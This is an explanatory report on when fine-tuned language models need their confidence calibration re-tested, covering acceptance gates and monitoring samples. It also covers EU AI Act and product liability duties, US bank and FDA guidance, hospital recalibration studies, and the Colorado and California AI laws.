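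Small samples explain some of these refusals. Even if a tester tried only one threshold and it accepted all 200 answers, the procedure would refuse a 10% error budget if more than 12 answers (6%) were wrong. Qwen 2.5 14B got about 8% of the science questions wrong, so it might have passed with a larger sample. More labels wouldn't help a model whose accepted answers are wrong more often than the budget allows.

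When a model's stated confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones, the sensible choices are to accept every answer or check every answer. Gemma 3 12B got 89% of the science questions right, but its stated confidence was almost useless for finding the other 11%. A firm that can tolerate that error rate could accept all the answers. Otherwise, it should have people check them all, or sort the work by something else it can measure, such as the type of claim.

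The insurance firm is in a slightly better position, because its tuned model ranks claims moderately well. Motor claims at 90% confidence just met the pass mark, so the firm could accept only those without review, once it has labelled enough of them to confirm the result. It could also return to the original model, whose top confidence band was right 88% of the time but covered only a fifth of the claims. If neither option passes, a person should check every claim.

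### What should prompt another test

A correction needs to be verified again when the checkpoint changes. Ma and colleagues fitted corrections to Qwen3 4B's confidence on school mathematics problems and applied them to Llama 3.1 8B on the same problems. Llama's ECE rose by 0.458 with one method and 0.658 with the other. On harder problems, the same transfer happened to help. Shen found an average ECE of 0.155 when models shared a temperature for each task, and 0.072 when each model had its own temperature for each task.

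The record of a correction should therefore name the checkpoint, signal, prompt and population it was fitted on. The firm can also decide in advance which changes require a new test, much as medical device makers can agree change plans with the US regulator.

| Change | What to run | New labels for the claims model |
|---|---|---|
| New tuning run, or a different epoch | Full test | None, if the old cases are recent and stayed out of training |
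| New base version | Full test and a new correction | As above |
| Merging with another model | Full test | As above |
| Compression | Smaller check | None at first |
| New prompt or chat template | Smaller check | None at first |
| New population | Full test | Yes, from the new population |
| Fall in observed accuracy | Full test | Yes, from recent claims |

A full test covers every confidence band and subgroup. For the smaller check, the firm runs the old and new versions on the same claims and compares their answers and confidence values. If these are nearly identical, calibration can't have changed much. If the new version gives different answers or accepts noticeably more claims, the firm should run a full test. Both tests can usually reuse the labels on old claims, but new letters need to be graded.

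A full test is most warranted after a new tuning run, since confidence scores can shift between epochs and training seeds. Merging models also changes confidence. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that merging instruction-tuned models with their pre-trained versions restored some lost calibration. *DisTaC* (2025) found that current merging methods work best when the source models are overconfident, and advises correcting the merged model afterwards. Corrections made to the source models before merging would be wasted.

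The effect of compression on calibration is harder to predict. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025), storing weights in 4 bits had mixed effects on Llama 2 7B's calibration, while 8 bits consistently improved it. For Phi-2, the 4-bit version was more stable. Because there is no general rule, the firm has to compare the model's calibration before and after compression.

The evidence on prompts is mixed too. When Shen reworded the prompt for three models, accuracy changed by at most four points and the models stayed just as overconfident. But Kim and Kang saw large changes in token probabilities. A smaller check will show how much a new prompt affects the model in question.

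A new population needs new labels because the old cases don't measure the model's error on it. Shen took thresholds chosen for a 20% error budget on the science questions and applied them to questions about common misconceptions. All five models tested exceeded the budget, by 1 to 31 points.

Some changes arrive without notice, for example when a host updates a model or customers start making different claims. A monthly sample can catch the large ones. Suppose the gate is right 90% of the time, staff label 100 randomly chosen accepted claims each month, and 17 or more errors trigger a full test. That would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If accuracy fell to 80%, the first monthly sample would catch it about 81% of the time. A fall to 85% would trigger the test in only about a third of months, so the firm should also add up the results over several months.

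## Who is legally bound in the European Union

No EU rule expressly requires anyone to re-test a model's calibration after fine-tuning. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, comes closest. From December 2027, it will require companies that supply "high-risk" systems to test them and declare their accuracy. These rules cover uses such as hiring and medical devices, but probably neither of the insurance firm's two models.

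The Act distinguishes a model, such as Llama 3.1, from an AI system, the working product built with it. A *provider* develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act, a company that puts a system into service for its own use is also a provider. A fine-tuner therefore has to determine whether it has made a new model under the Act, and then whether its system is high-risk.

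### Does fine-tuning create a new general-purpose model?

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images from text, or video from text. The provider must document the model, inform companies that build systems with it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

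Most fine-tuners are exempt from these duties under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission presumes a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the compute (number of operations) used to train the original.

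A fine-tuner often can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model. For these cases, Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the fallback thresholds as a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

To see how far an ordinary fine-tune falls below these thresholds, suppose a company tunes a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. A common estimate of training compute is

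$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. The 6 is made up of about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how the parameter should change. The fine-tune takes

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1 \times 10^{8}) = 4.8 \times 10^{18} \text{ operations.}$$

If the developer trained the original on 15 trillion tokens, that took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold is a third of this, or 2.4 × 10²³. That is 50,000 times what the fine-tune used. To reach it, the company would have to train on 5 trillion tokens. If the company didn't know the original figure and used the lower fallback, the threshold would still be about 7,000 times what the fine-tune used.

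Providers can also estimate compute from processor use, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*. A processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish this fine-tune in a little over three hours but would need about 19 years to reach the threshold.

Calibration may still have changed, since it did in the experiments described earlier, which used far less data. The test in the guidelines doesn't mention calibration, and DAC Beachcroft notes that the guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy".

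The compute threshold applies only to third parties. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that, under the guidelines, further training by the original provider never creates a new model, because it is part of the same model's lifecycle. The pre-trained and post-trained versions of GPT-4 would therefore count as one model, even though their calibration is very different.

Even a fine-tuner that crossed the threshold would have little reason to measure calibration. The Commission limits the fine-tuner's documentation to the changes it made and the new training data it used. From this, a customer could learn, for example, that the fine-tuner had trained the model on insurance letters, but not how often the model's answers at 80% confidence were right.

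The guidelines aren't legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can also assess modifications case by case, so a small fine-tune with a dramatic effect could in theory count as a new model. But the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the compute threshold (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). For nearly all fine-tuners, any duty to re-test will have to come from the Act's rules on AI systems.

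### Is the system high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The first group consists of systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, if an outside body must assess the product. Many medical devices are in this group. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

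Annex III covers insurance only for assessing risks and setting prices for individuals' life and health cover. The firm's models answer questions about policies and sort claims, so they are probably not high-risk, even if a badly calibrated gate could cost a lot of money. If the firm tuned a model to price life insurance, it would become the provider of a high-risk system.

A system in one of the listed areas can avoid the label if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a person's assessment. The provider has to document this conclusion, and the authorities can reject it. A tool that summarises job applications might qualify, but one that scores and ranks applicants would be much less likely to.

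### When fine-tuning makes someone the provider

A company that builds a hiring tool from a downloaded model is the tool's provider from the start. The position is more complicated when the company fine-tunes a system that someone else has already supplied. Article 25(1) makes it the provider in two situations that matter here:

- It makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk (point b).
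- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk (point c).

In the second situation, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model's weights. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that connects a general-purpose chat system to software that ranks job applicants.

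Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A conformity assessment is the process of showing that a system meets those requirements. Providers carry it out themselves for most uses listed in Annex III.

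After a substantial modification, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same organisation continues to use the system. CERRE notes that the Commission's general guide to product rules allows the provider to keep tests and documents for aspects that the modification didn't affect. Fine-tuning can affect any of the model's outputs, so old calibration results would be hard to keep on this basis.

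The table adapts CERRE's examples of changes to a hiring tool that a vendor has assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level retail jobs.

| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The employer adds staff performance data and video analysis, and uses the tool for promotions | Probably a substantial modification, which makes the employer the provider |
| The employer extends the tool to all its job vacancies | Unclear, because the purpose is wider but similar |
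| The employer retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications | Unclear, because performance may shift between groups of applicants |
| The employer lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | Unclear, because the risks may change although the model doesn't |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one | Depends on whether the original assessment allowed for it; the vendor remains the provider |

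Routine retraining is the case closest to an ordinary fine-tune, and the definition is hard to apply to it. The employer becomes the provider if the retraining was not foreseen in the original assessment and affects compliance. The employer can't know whether compliance is affected without testing the system, so an employer that skips the test could take on all the provider's duties without noticing.

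A vendor can reduce this uncertainty by planning for fine-tuning in its original assessment. For example, it could allow customers to retrain the model on their own applications, provided that a test on recent cases shows that at least 87% of the accepted decisions are right. A fine-tune that met this condition would be a foreseen change and so not a substantial modification. Similarly, under Article 43(4), changes to systems that continue to learn in use are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. CERRE observes that the breadth of the vendor's assessment also determines who bears the burden of later reassessments. A narrow assessment leaves more of that burden to customers.

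### Does "accuracy" include calibration?

A fine-tuner that becomes the provider of a high-risk system can't rely only on the old test results. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect, the metrics, and any known circumstances that could change that accuracy. Article 15 requires an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy throughout the system's life. Whether the provider must also re-test calibration depends partly on what "accuracy" means.

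Neither article mentions calibration. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define the terms in Article 15. In the usual technical sense, accuracy doesn't include calibration.

The wording of the European Commission's *Article 15* also gives some support to a narrow reading. It asks the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but it requires only "levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" to be declared in the instructions. If calibration is one of the other performance metrics, this duty does not cover it.

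The recitals, which explain a law's purpose but don't create duties, support a broader reading. The European Commission's *Recital 74* calls for the instructions to declare "the expected level of performance metrics", without limiting these to accuracy. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. If that purpose is to accept reliable decisions and send the rest to staff, a system with a badly set threshold for accepting decisions performs poorly even if its model is usually right.

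Other requirements support including calibration more strongly than the word "accuracy" does. Article 13 also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. If a hiring tool reports 90% confidence that an applicant lacks a required qualification, recruiters can't interpret that number properly unless they know how often such judgements are right. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must also be able to understand its limitations and guard against relying on it too much.

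If the confidence value stays inside the product, the provider may have to test it under the ordinary meaning of accuracy. For example, the tool might reject applicants automatically when its confidence is at least 90% and leave the others to a recruiter. The share of automatic rejections that are right is the accuracy of the tool's own decisions. A fine-tuner that had become the provider would need to measure this share again and declare it, but wouldn't necessarily have to calculate an ECE or test confidence values that the product never uses.

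Harmonised standards, which are technical standards from the European standards bodies, could settle the question. The law presumes that a system that follows them meets the corresponding requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. So no finished standard specifies whether providers should report calibration as part of accuracy.

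The quality management rules in Article 17 could still prompt a re-test, because they require a provider to write down which tests it will run before, during and after development, and how often. A provider whose product shows confidence values to users, or acts on them, would struggle to defend leaving calibration out. For other high-risk systems, a duty to test calibration is doubtful.

### What the base developer and the original vendor owe

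Article 53 requires the base developer to give system builders enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The Commission's summary of the required documents lists the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical specifications, instructions for integration, and information about the data, but not accuracy or calibration figures. A system builder could argue that known overconfidence is a limitation that the developer should disclose, but the developer would still not have to test for overconfidence.

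Many open-weight developers don't have to provide even these documents. They are exempt if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely, the weights and information about the architecture are public, and the model is free of charge, unless it poses systemic risk. Qwen3's Apache licence probably meets the licence condition, so a firm that tunes a small Qwen3 model may have no right under Article 53 to any documents from Alibaba.

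These model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

Article 25 offers a fine-tuner more help, and the EU strengthened it in 2026. Suppose the employer in CERRE's example becomes the provider of the modified hiring tool. The vendor stops being the provider of that version but has to cooperate with the employer. Under the new wording in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the vendor must, where relevant:

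- supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance
- disclose known limitations and ways in which the system fails
- provide targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The vendor's duty to cooperate could give the employer much of what it needs for a before-and-after comparison, such as the original system's test results and a way to run it. The vendor of a system that isn't high-risk can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change it into a high-risk one. A vendor whose tool was high-risk from the start presumably can't rely on this exception. The duty also doesn't override trade secret protection.

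A different part of the article covers a base developer that supplies only the model. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. A fine-tuner could use this agreement to secure what it needs for a re-test.

Suppliers of free and open-source tools don't need such an agreement unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. Read literally, the rule requires Alibaba to have a written agreement with anyone who downloads Qwen3 and builds a hiring tool with it. The article doesn't specify how a developer could make agreements with users it doesn't know.

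The 2026 amendments also added fines for breaking either duty. The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

CERRE notes that the Act doesn't appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The original provider may therefore not know that it has a duty to cooperate until the new provider asks, and it can't warn the customer that a declared accuracy figure no longer applies.

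### What deployers owe

A deployer that hasn't modified a high-risk system has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

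Whether this monitoring includes calibration depends largely on the provider's instructions. If the instructions require staff to check 100 accepted decisions a month, the deployer has to organise those checks. If they only recommend "regular monitoring", the deployer could comply by watching for breakdowns and complaints, which may not reveal that a gate has slipped from 90% to 80%. A provider that wants to detect such changes should specify the sample size and the error rate that calls for action.

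Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law. For example, an insurer that used a high-risk system to price life insurance could monitor it under those rules, but it would also have a provider's duties if it had built or substantially modified the system.

### When one system's update affects another

The Act assigns duties system by system, but a confidence value or risk score from one system may feed into another. CERRE describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk of death or serious complications from surgery. A second, in the operating room, uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. A third monitors patients on the ward after surgery and sets its alarms more sensitively for those with a high estimated risk. The fourth plans the hospital's beds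 using the ward system's output.

The vendor of the risk system recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned for such updates, so this one is probably not a substantial modification. But the anaesthesia and ward systems may now receive scores outside the range their vendors tested.

A more accurate risk score can cause harm, as this invented example shows. Suppose the old model gave a group of elderly patients a 12% risk of serious complications, when the true figure was 8%. The ward system uses sensitive alarms for any patient above 10%. After the update, the risk system correctly gives these patients 8%, so the ward system switches them to less sensitive alarms, which nobody has tested for safety in this group. The ward system may now miss patients it would previously have caught, even though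 its vendor has changed nothing.

It is unclear who has to re-test in this case. The risk system's vendor has improved its product within an approved plan, and the ward system's vendor may not know about the update. The hospital has to monitor each system and report risks, and it is the only party that necessarily knows how the four are connected. But it may not be able to tell from each system's instructions that the combination needs testing. CERRE doesn't propose a specific answer, but asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility. Until there is such guidance, the hospital would do well to require notice of every recalibration in its contracts, and to replay recent cases through the connected systems before accepting a recalibration.

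### Dates and missing guidance

The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reported. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to.

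Systems already on the market by those dates can stay outside the rules until someone significantly changes their design. A recital in the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. An employer that buys a hiring tool in early 2027 could keep using it unchanged, but an unplanned fine-tune in 2028 might bring it under the full rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

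The Commission has published little guidance on how to apply these rules to fine-tuning. It released draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*), but these cover only which systems are high-risk, with guidance on the duties themselves to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). In June, CERRE described the guidelines on substantial modification and the value chain as forthcoming, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published them by early December. It must also issue guidance on providers' monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

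CERRE recommends that the guidelines include examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial. It lists fine-tuning on different data as a change that can alter a system's risks, and suggests performance thresholds where practical. A threshold for the accuracy of accepted decisions would suit a gate well. CERRE also wants routine updates to generally stay outside the regime. That would spare companies a lot of work, and CERRE's members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider periodically reassessing the combined effect of small updates, which could otherwise go unnoticed.

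### Liability for damage

The AI Act allows authorities to fine a provider, but it doesn't entitle people harmed by a faulty system to compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, does entitle them to compensation for some kinds of harm. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless.

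Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service is liable as a manufacturer. A modification is substantial if product safety law classes it as substantial, so the AI Act's definition would probably apply to high-risk systems. If that law sets no threshold, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk.

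A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect concerns a part of the product that its modification didn't affect. This is difficult after fine-tuning, which can change a model's behaviour on almost any input. Testing calibration before and after fine-tuning could help, because it might show that the original model was just as overconfident on the same cases. A fine-tuner would lack this evidence if it kept no results from the original model and could no longer access it.

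The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who uploads a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face is therefore unlikely to be liable under it, but a vendor that builds the model into a commercial product can be.

The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. If someone substantially modifies an older system through a software update after that date, the modified version counts as a new product, so a fine-tune in 2027 could bring a 2025 system under the new rules.

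The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. A patient could claim for an injury caused by a defective fine-tuned ward system that failed to raise an alarm. A customer who lost money because the insurance firm's model gave a wrong answer about a policy would have to rely on contract law or other national rules.

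## Who is bound under US law and in banking and medicine

In the United States, whether anyone has to re-test a fine-tuned model depends mostly on the industry that uses it. Bank supervisors expect banks to compare their models' predictions with actual outcomes, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls changes to medical devices. General AI and consumer protection laws cover more companies but set much weaker requirements for how well a model works.

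### Bank models and the end of SR 11-7

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, the main US document on testing bank models until 2026. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13.

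The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates, such as a borrower's chance of default. Banks generally validate such a model before they first use it and then monitor it. How often they revalidate it depends partly on how often and how much it changes.

Validation includes "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with real outcomes. If the outputs are probabilities, this amounts to a calibration test. Suppose a bank's model gives each of 2,000 loans a 5% chance of default. The bank should expect about 100 defaults, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 120. If 150 borrowers default, the model is underestimating the risk. The guidance lists adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment as possible responses.

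The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. But the agencies can act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

### Why the bank answers for a vendor's model

A bank that buys a model often can't see the vendor's code, data or methods, but the guidance says the same principles apply. The bank should learn how the model works and how well it performs, have it validated by its own staff or an outside party, and keep checking it against outcomes. If the model has been customised for the bank, validation should also cover the changes, with a record of what they were and why they were made. A fine-tune on the bank's own records would count as customisation.

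The legal reason is that a bank remains responsible for operating safely and lawfully when it hires someone else. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* says that a bank's use of third parties "does not diminish its responsibility". The practical reason is that similar models can carry different risks at different banks, as the 2026 guidance notes, and the bank, unlike the vendor, knows how much money depends on each prediction. The bank also learns which borrowers defaulted.

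The guidance also recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get things changed. At a bank, people who did not fine-tune the model would therefore also judge its test results.

### Generative AI in banks

A footnote in the 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions) on the grounds that they are new and changing fast, but the principles still apply to other kinds of AI. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects that the exclusion leaves bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves.

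If a bank sorts customers' complaints with an older text classifier such as RoBERTa, which outputs only a category and a probability, that model is plausibly in scope. If the bank replaces it with a fine-tuned Llama that does the same job, the new model may fall under the exclusion, which is odd because its confidence is harder to define and more likely to shift with the prompt. The guidance doesn't explain how to classify a generative model that produces only labels. For tools outside its scope, banks are expected to choose suitable controls through their general risk management.

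The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). A recent executive order gave the name "super intelligence" to what earlier laws called artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots as well as more advanced systems. The framework's text (OCC, 2026) describes sixteen areas examiners can look at, including testing, performance monitoring and vendor risk. It suggests that controls could get stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is.

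Under the OCC's supervisory framework, a bank may reassess a use of AI when a material change occurs, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Fine-tuning would often be such a change. The framework also treats some model risk management principles as useful for generative AI, with the scope and frequency of the work depending on how fast the system changes and how much it relies on third-party models. Reassessment is optional under the framework, which, the law firm stresses, creates no new expectations or enforceable requirements.

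Examiners can still ask about AI, and banks tend to prepare answers. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June. In September, state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, got their own questions, document requests and risk tiers (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). A bank that fine-tunes a language model has no explicit federal duty to re-test the model's calibration, but if it skips the test, it may have to explain why to an examiner.

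### Medical devices and planned changes

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose or treat patients, with exceptions for some tools that only support a clinician's own judgement. A manufacturer normally needs to make a new FDA submission before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This requirement suits devices that rarely change, such as pacemakers, better than models that their makers retrain twice a year.

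A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for such changes in advance. The FDA authorises the plan as part of the device's marketing application, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a further version in August 2025. A plan should describe the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*).

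Suppose a company sells software that reads radiology reports and estimates the chance that each describes an urgent finding. It built the software by fine-tuning an open-weight model. Its plan might look like this:

- **The change.** Every six months the company fine-tunes the model on new reports of the same kind.
- **The test.** It runs the old and new versions on 1,000 recent reports from five hospitals, two of which supplied no training data. Of the reports that the new version calls at least 90% likely to be urgent, at least 87% must be urgent. It must also miss no more urgent reports than the old version.
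- **The effects.** The main danger is overconfidence at hospitals with few urgent cases, so the company checks each hospital separately. If the new version fails, the old one stays in use.

If the company later wanted the software to advise patients directly, that would be a new intended use and would need a new submission. The FDA's guidance also covers when other modifications still need one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Like the bank guidance, the FDA's guidance isn't binding. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, quotes the FDA's standard statement that its guidance does not create "legally enforceable responsibilities". But the rules behind the guidance and the need for authorisation are binding.

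The device manufacturer has to do the testing, even if it got the model from someone else. A developer that releases a general-purpose model without a medical purpose isn't normally a device manufacturer, so Meta wouldn't have to test the radiology software just because it contains Llama. If the manufacturer switches to a newer Llama checkpoint, it has to decide whether its plan covers the switch and then run the tests again.

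FDA rules give a manufacturer's duties to any "remanufacturer", meaning anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use. Read literally, this could include a hospital that fine-tunes the vendor's software itself, but it's less clear how the FDA would treat a hospital that did so only for its own patients. It is safer for the vendor's plan to include local adaptation, with a test that each hospital's version must pass.

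The structure of these plans does not require a calibration test. In the example, the company chose to include the 87% condition. The FDA would have good reason to ask for a calibration test if the software shows doctors a percentage.

### Recalibrating a model at each hospital

Medical researchers have studied how a model's calibration can fail in new conditions for much longer than AI researchers have. A model that predicts patients' risks well at one hospital often gets them wrong at another, because the patients, the treatments or the way staff record data differ. These studies involve a new population rather than fine-tuning, so the model's weights are unchanged, but anyone relying on the predictions still needs to know whether an old calibration figure holds.

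A well-known example is a model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of them. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

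They concluded that both ranking and calibration were poor. Recalibration could have corrected the risk figures but, like temperature scaling, would have done little to improve the ranking.

When a model already ranks patients by risk acceptably, a small correction can be enough. In *Updating methods improved the performance of a clinical prediction model in new patients*, Janssen, Moons and colleagues (2008) used data from 752 new patients to update a model that predicts severe pain after surgery. They tried five methods, from simple recalibration to more extensive revision, and tested the updated versions on another 283 patients, of whom 100 had severe pain. Simple recalibration improved calibration about as much as the extensive revisions did, and none of the methods improved the ranking.

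The simplest kind of recalibration multiplies the odds of every prediction by the same number, as the shift $b$ does in Platt scaling. If a hospital finds that the outcome is less common than the model predicts, it might halve the odds. A predicted risk of 40% has odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67. Half of that is 0.33, or a risk of 25%. A predicted risk of 70% becomes 54%. A hospital needs far less data to estimate this one number than to train a new model.

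Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, proposing that each hospital test a clinical model before using it and repeat the test for as long as the model remains in use. Researchers usually validate a model at one or two other hospitals and then treat it as ready for general use. Youssef and colleagues argue that success at those hospitals can't guarantee that the model will work at the next one, or at the same hospitals a few years later.

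A small hospital would struggle to do this alone. Riley and colleagues calculated that a test of one covid-19 model needed 949 patients. A hospital that treats 60 such patients a month would need almost 16 months to reach that number, by which time the vendor might have replaced the model. Several small hospitals could pool their results, although pooling can hide a problem at one of them. Alternatively, a hospital could check only the predictions near the threshold at which its doctors act.

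### Colorado's law on automated decisions

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad AI law, but it repealed and replaced that law before it took full effect. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As of May, a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could have delayed it, but National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) still gave that date in July.

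The new law covers technology that materially influences "consequential decisions" about people, in areas such as employment, lending, housing, insurance and health care. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), a company becomes a developer if it supplies such a system commercially, makes a component intended for one, or intentionally and substantially modifies another system so that the law covers it.

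Ordinary fine-tuning may not count as a substantial modification. The change has to be deliberate and has to materially alter the system's "intended, documented, advertised, configured, or contracted use", according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026). A company that tunes a general writing assistant to rank job applicants has changed its use, so it becomes a developer. Tuning an existing ranking tool on newer applications doesn't change the tool's use. Because the test is based on use and not performance, this tuning wouldn't count as a substantial modification even if the tool's answers at 90% confidence were now right only 80% of the time.

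The law also requires developers to tell deployers about material updates that may affect how the system performs. A vendor that fine-tunes its own ranking tool would have to tell its customers if the change is material. The vendor must also keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years, which would help customers match test results to model versions. A base model's developer generally isn't responsible if someone builds the model into a covered system without the developer's actual knowledge.

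The replacement law covers calibration only indirectly, by requiring developers to describe the system's known limitations and give instructions for monitoring it. A vendor would have to disclose that its tool is overconfident only if it knew, so a vendor that never tested the tool would have nothing to disclose. The 2024 law would have required impact assessments and a risk management policy, which might have led companies to test, but the replacement dropped both requirements.

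The law covers decisions on insurance claims, but not administrative routing or customer service triage. If the insurance firm uses a model to sort claims into categories, this appears to be routing unless the category determines whether the firm pays. Even when it does, the law generally treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's separate insurance rules on algorithms. The law also excludes FDA-regulated medical devices from most of its requirements.

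Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the law. Violations count as deceptive trade practices, with penalties of up to $20,000 each, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement, if it can be corrected.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, regulates developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It mainly addresses catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model of this size or a substantially modified version of one. The largest companies must also publish their approach to managing catastrophic risks.

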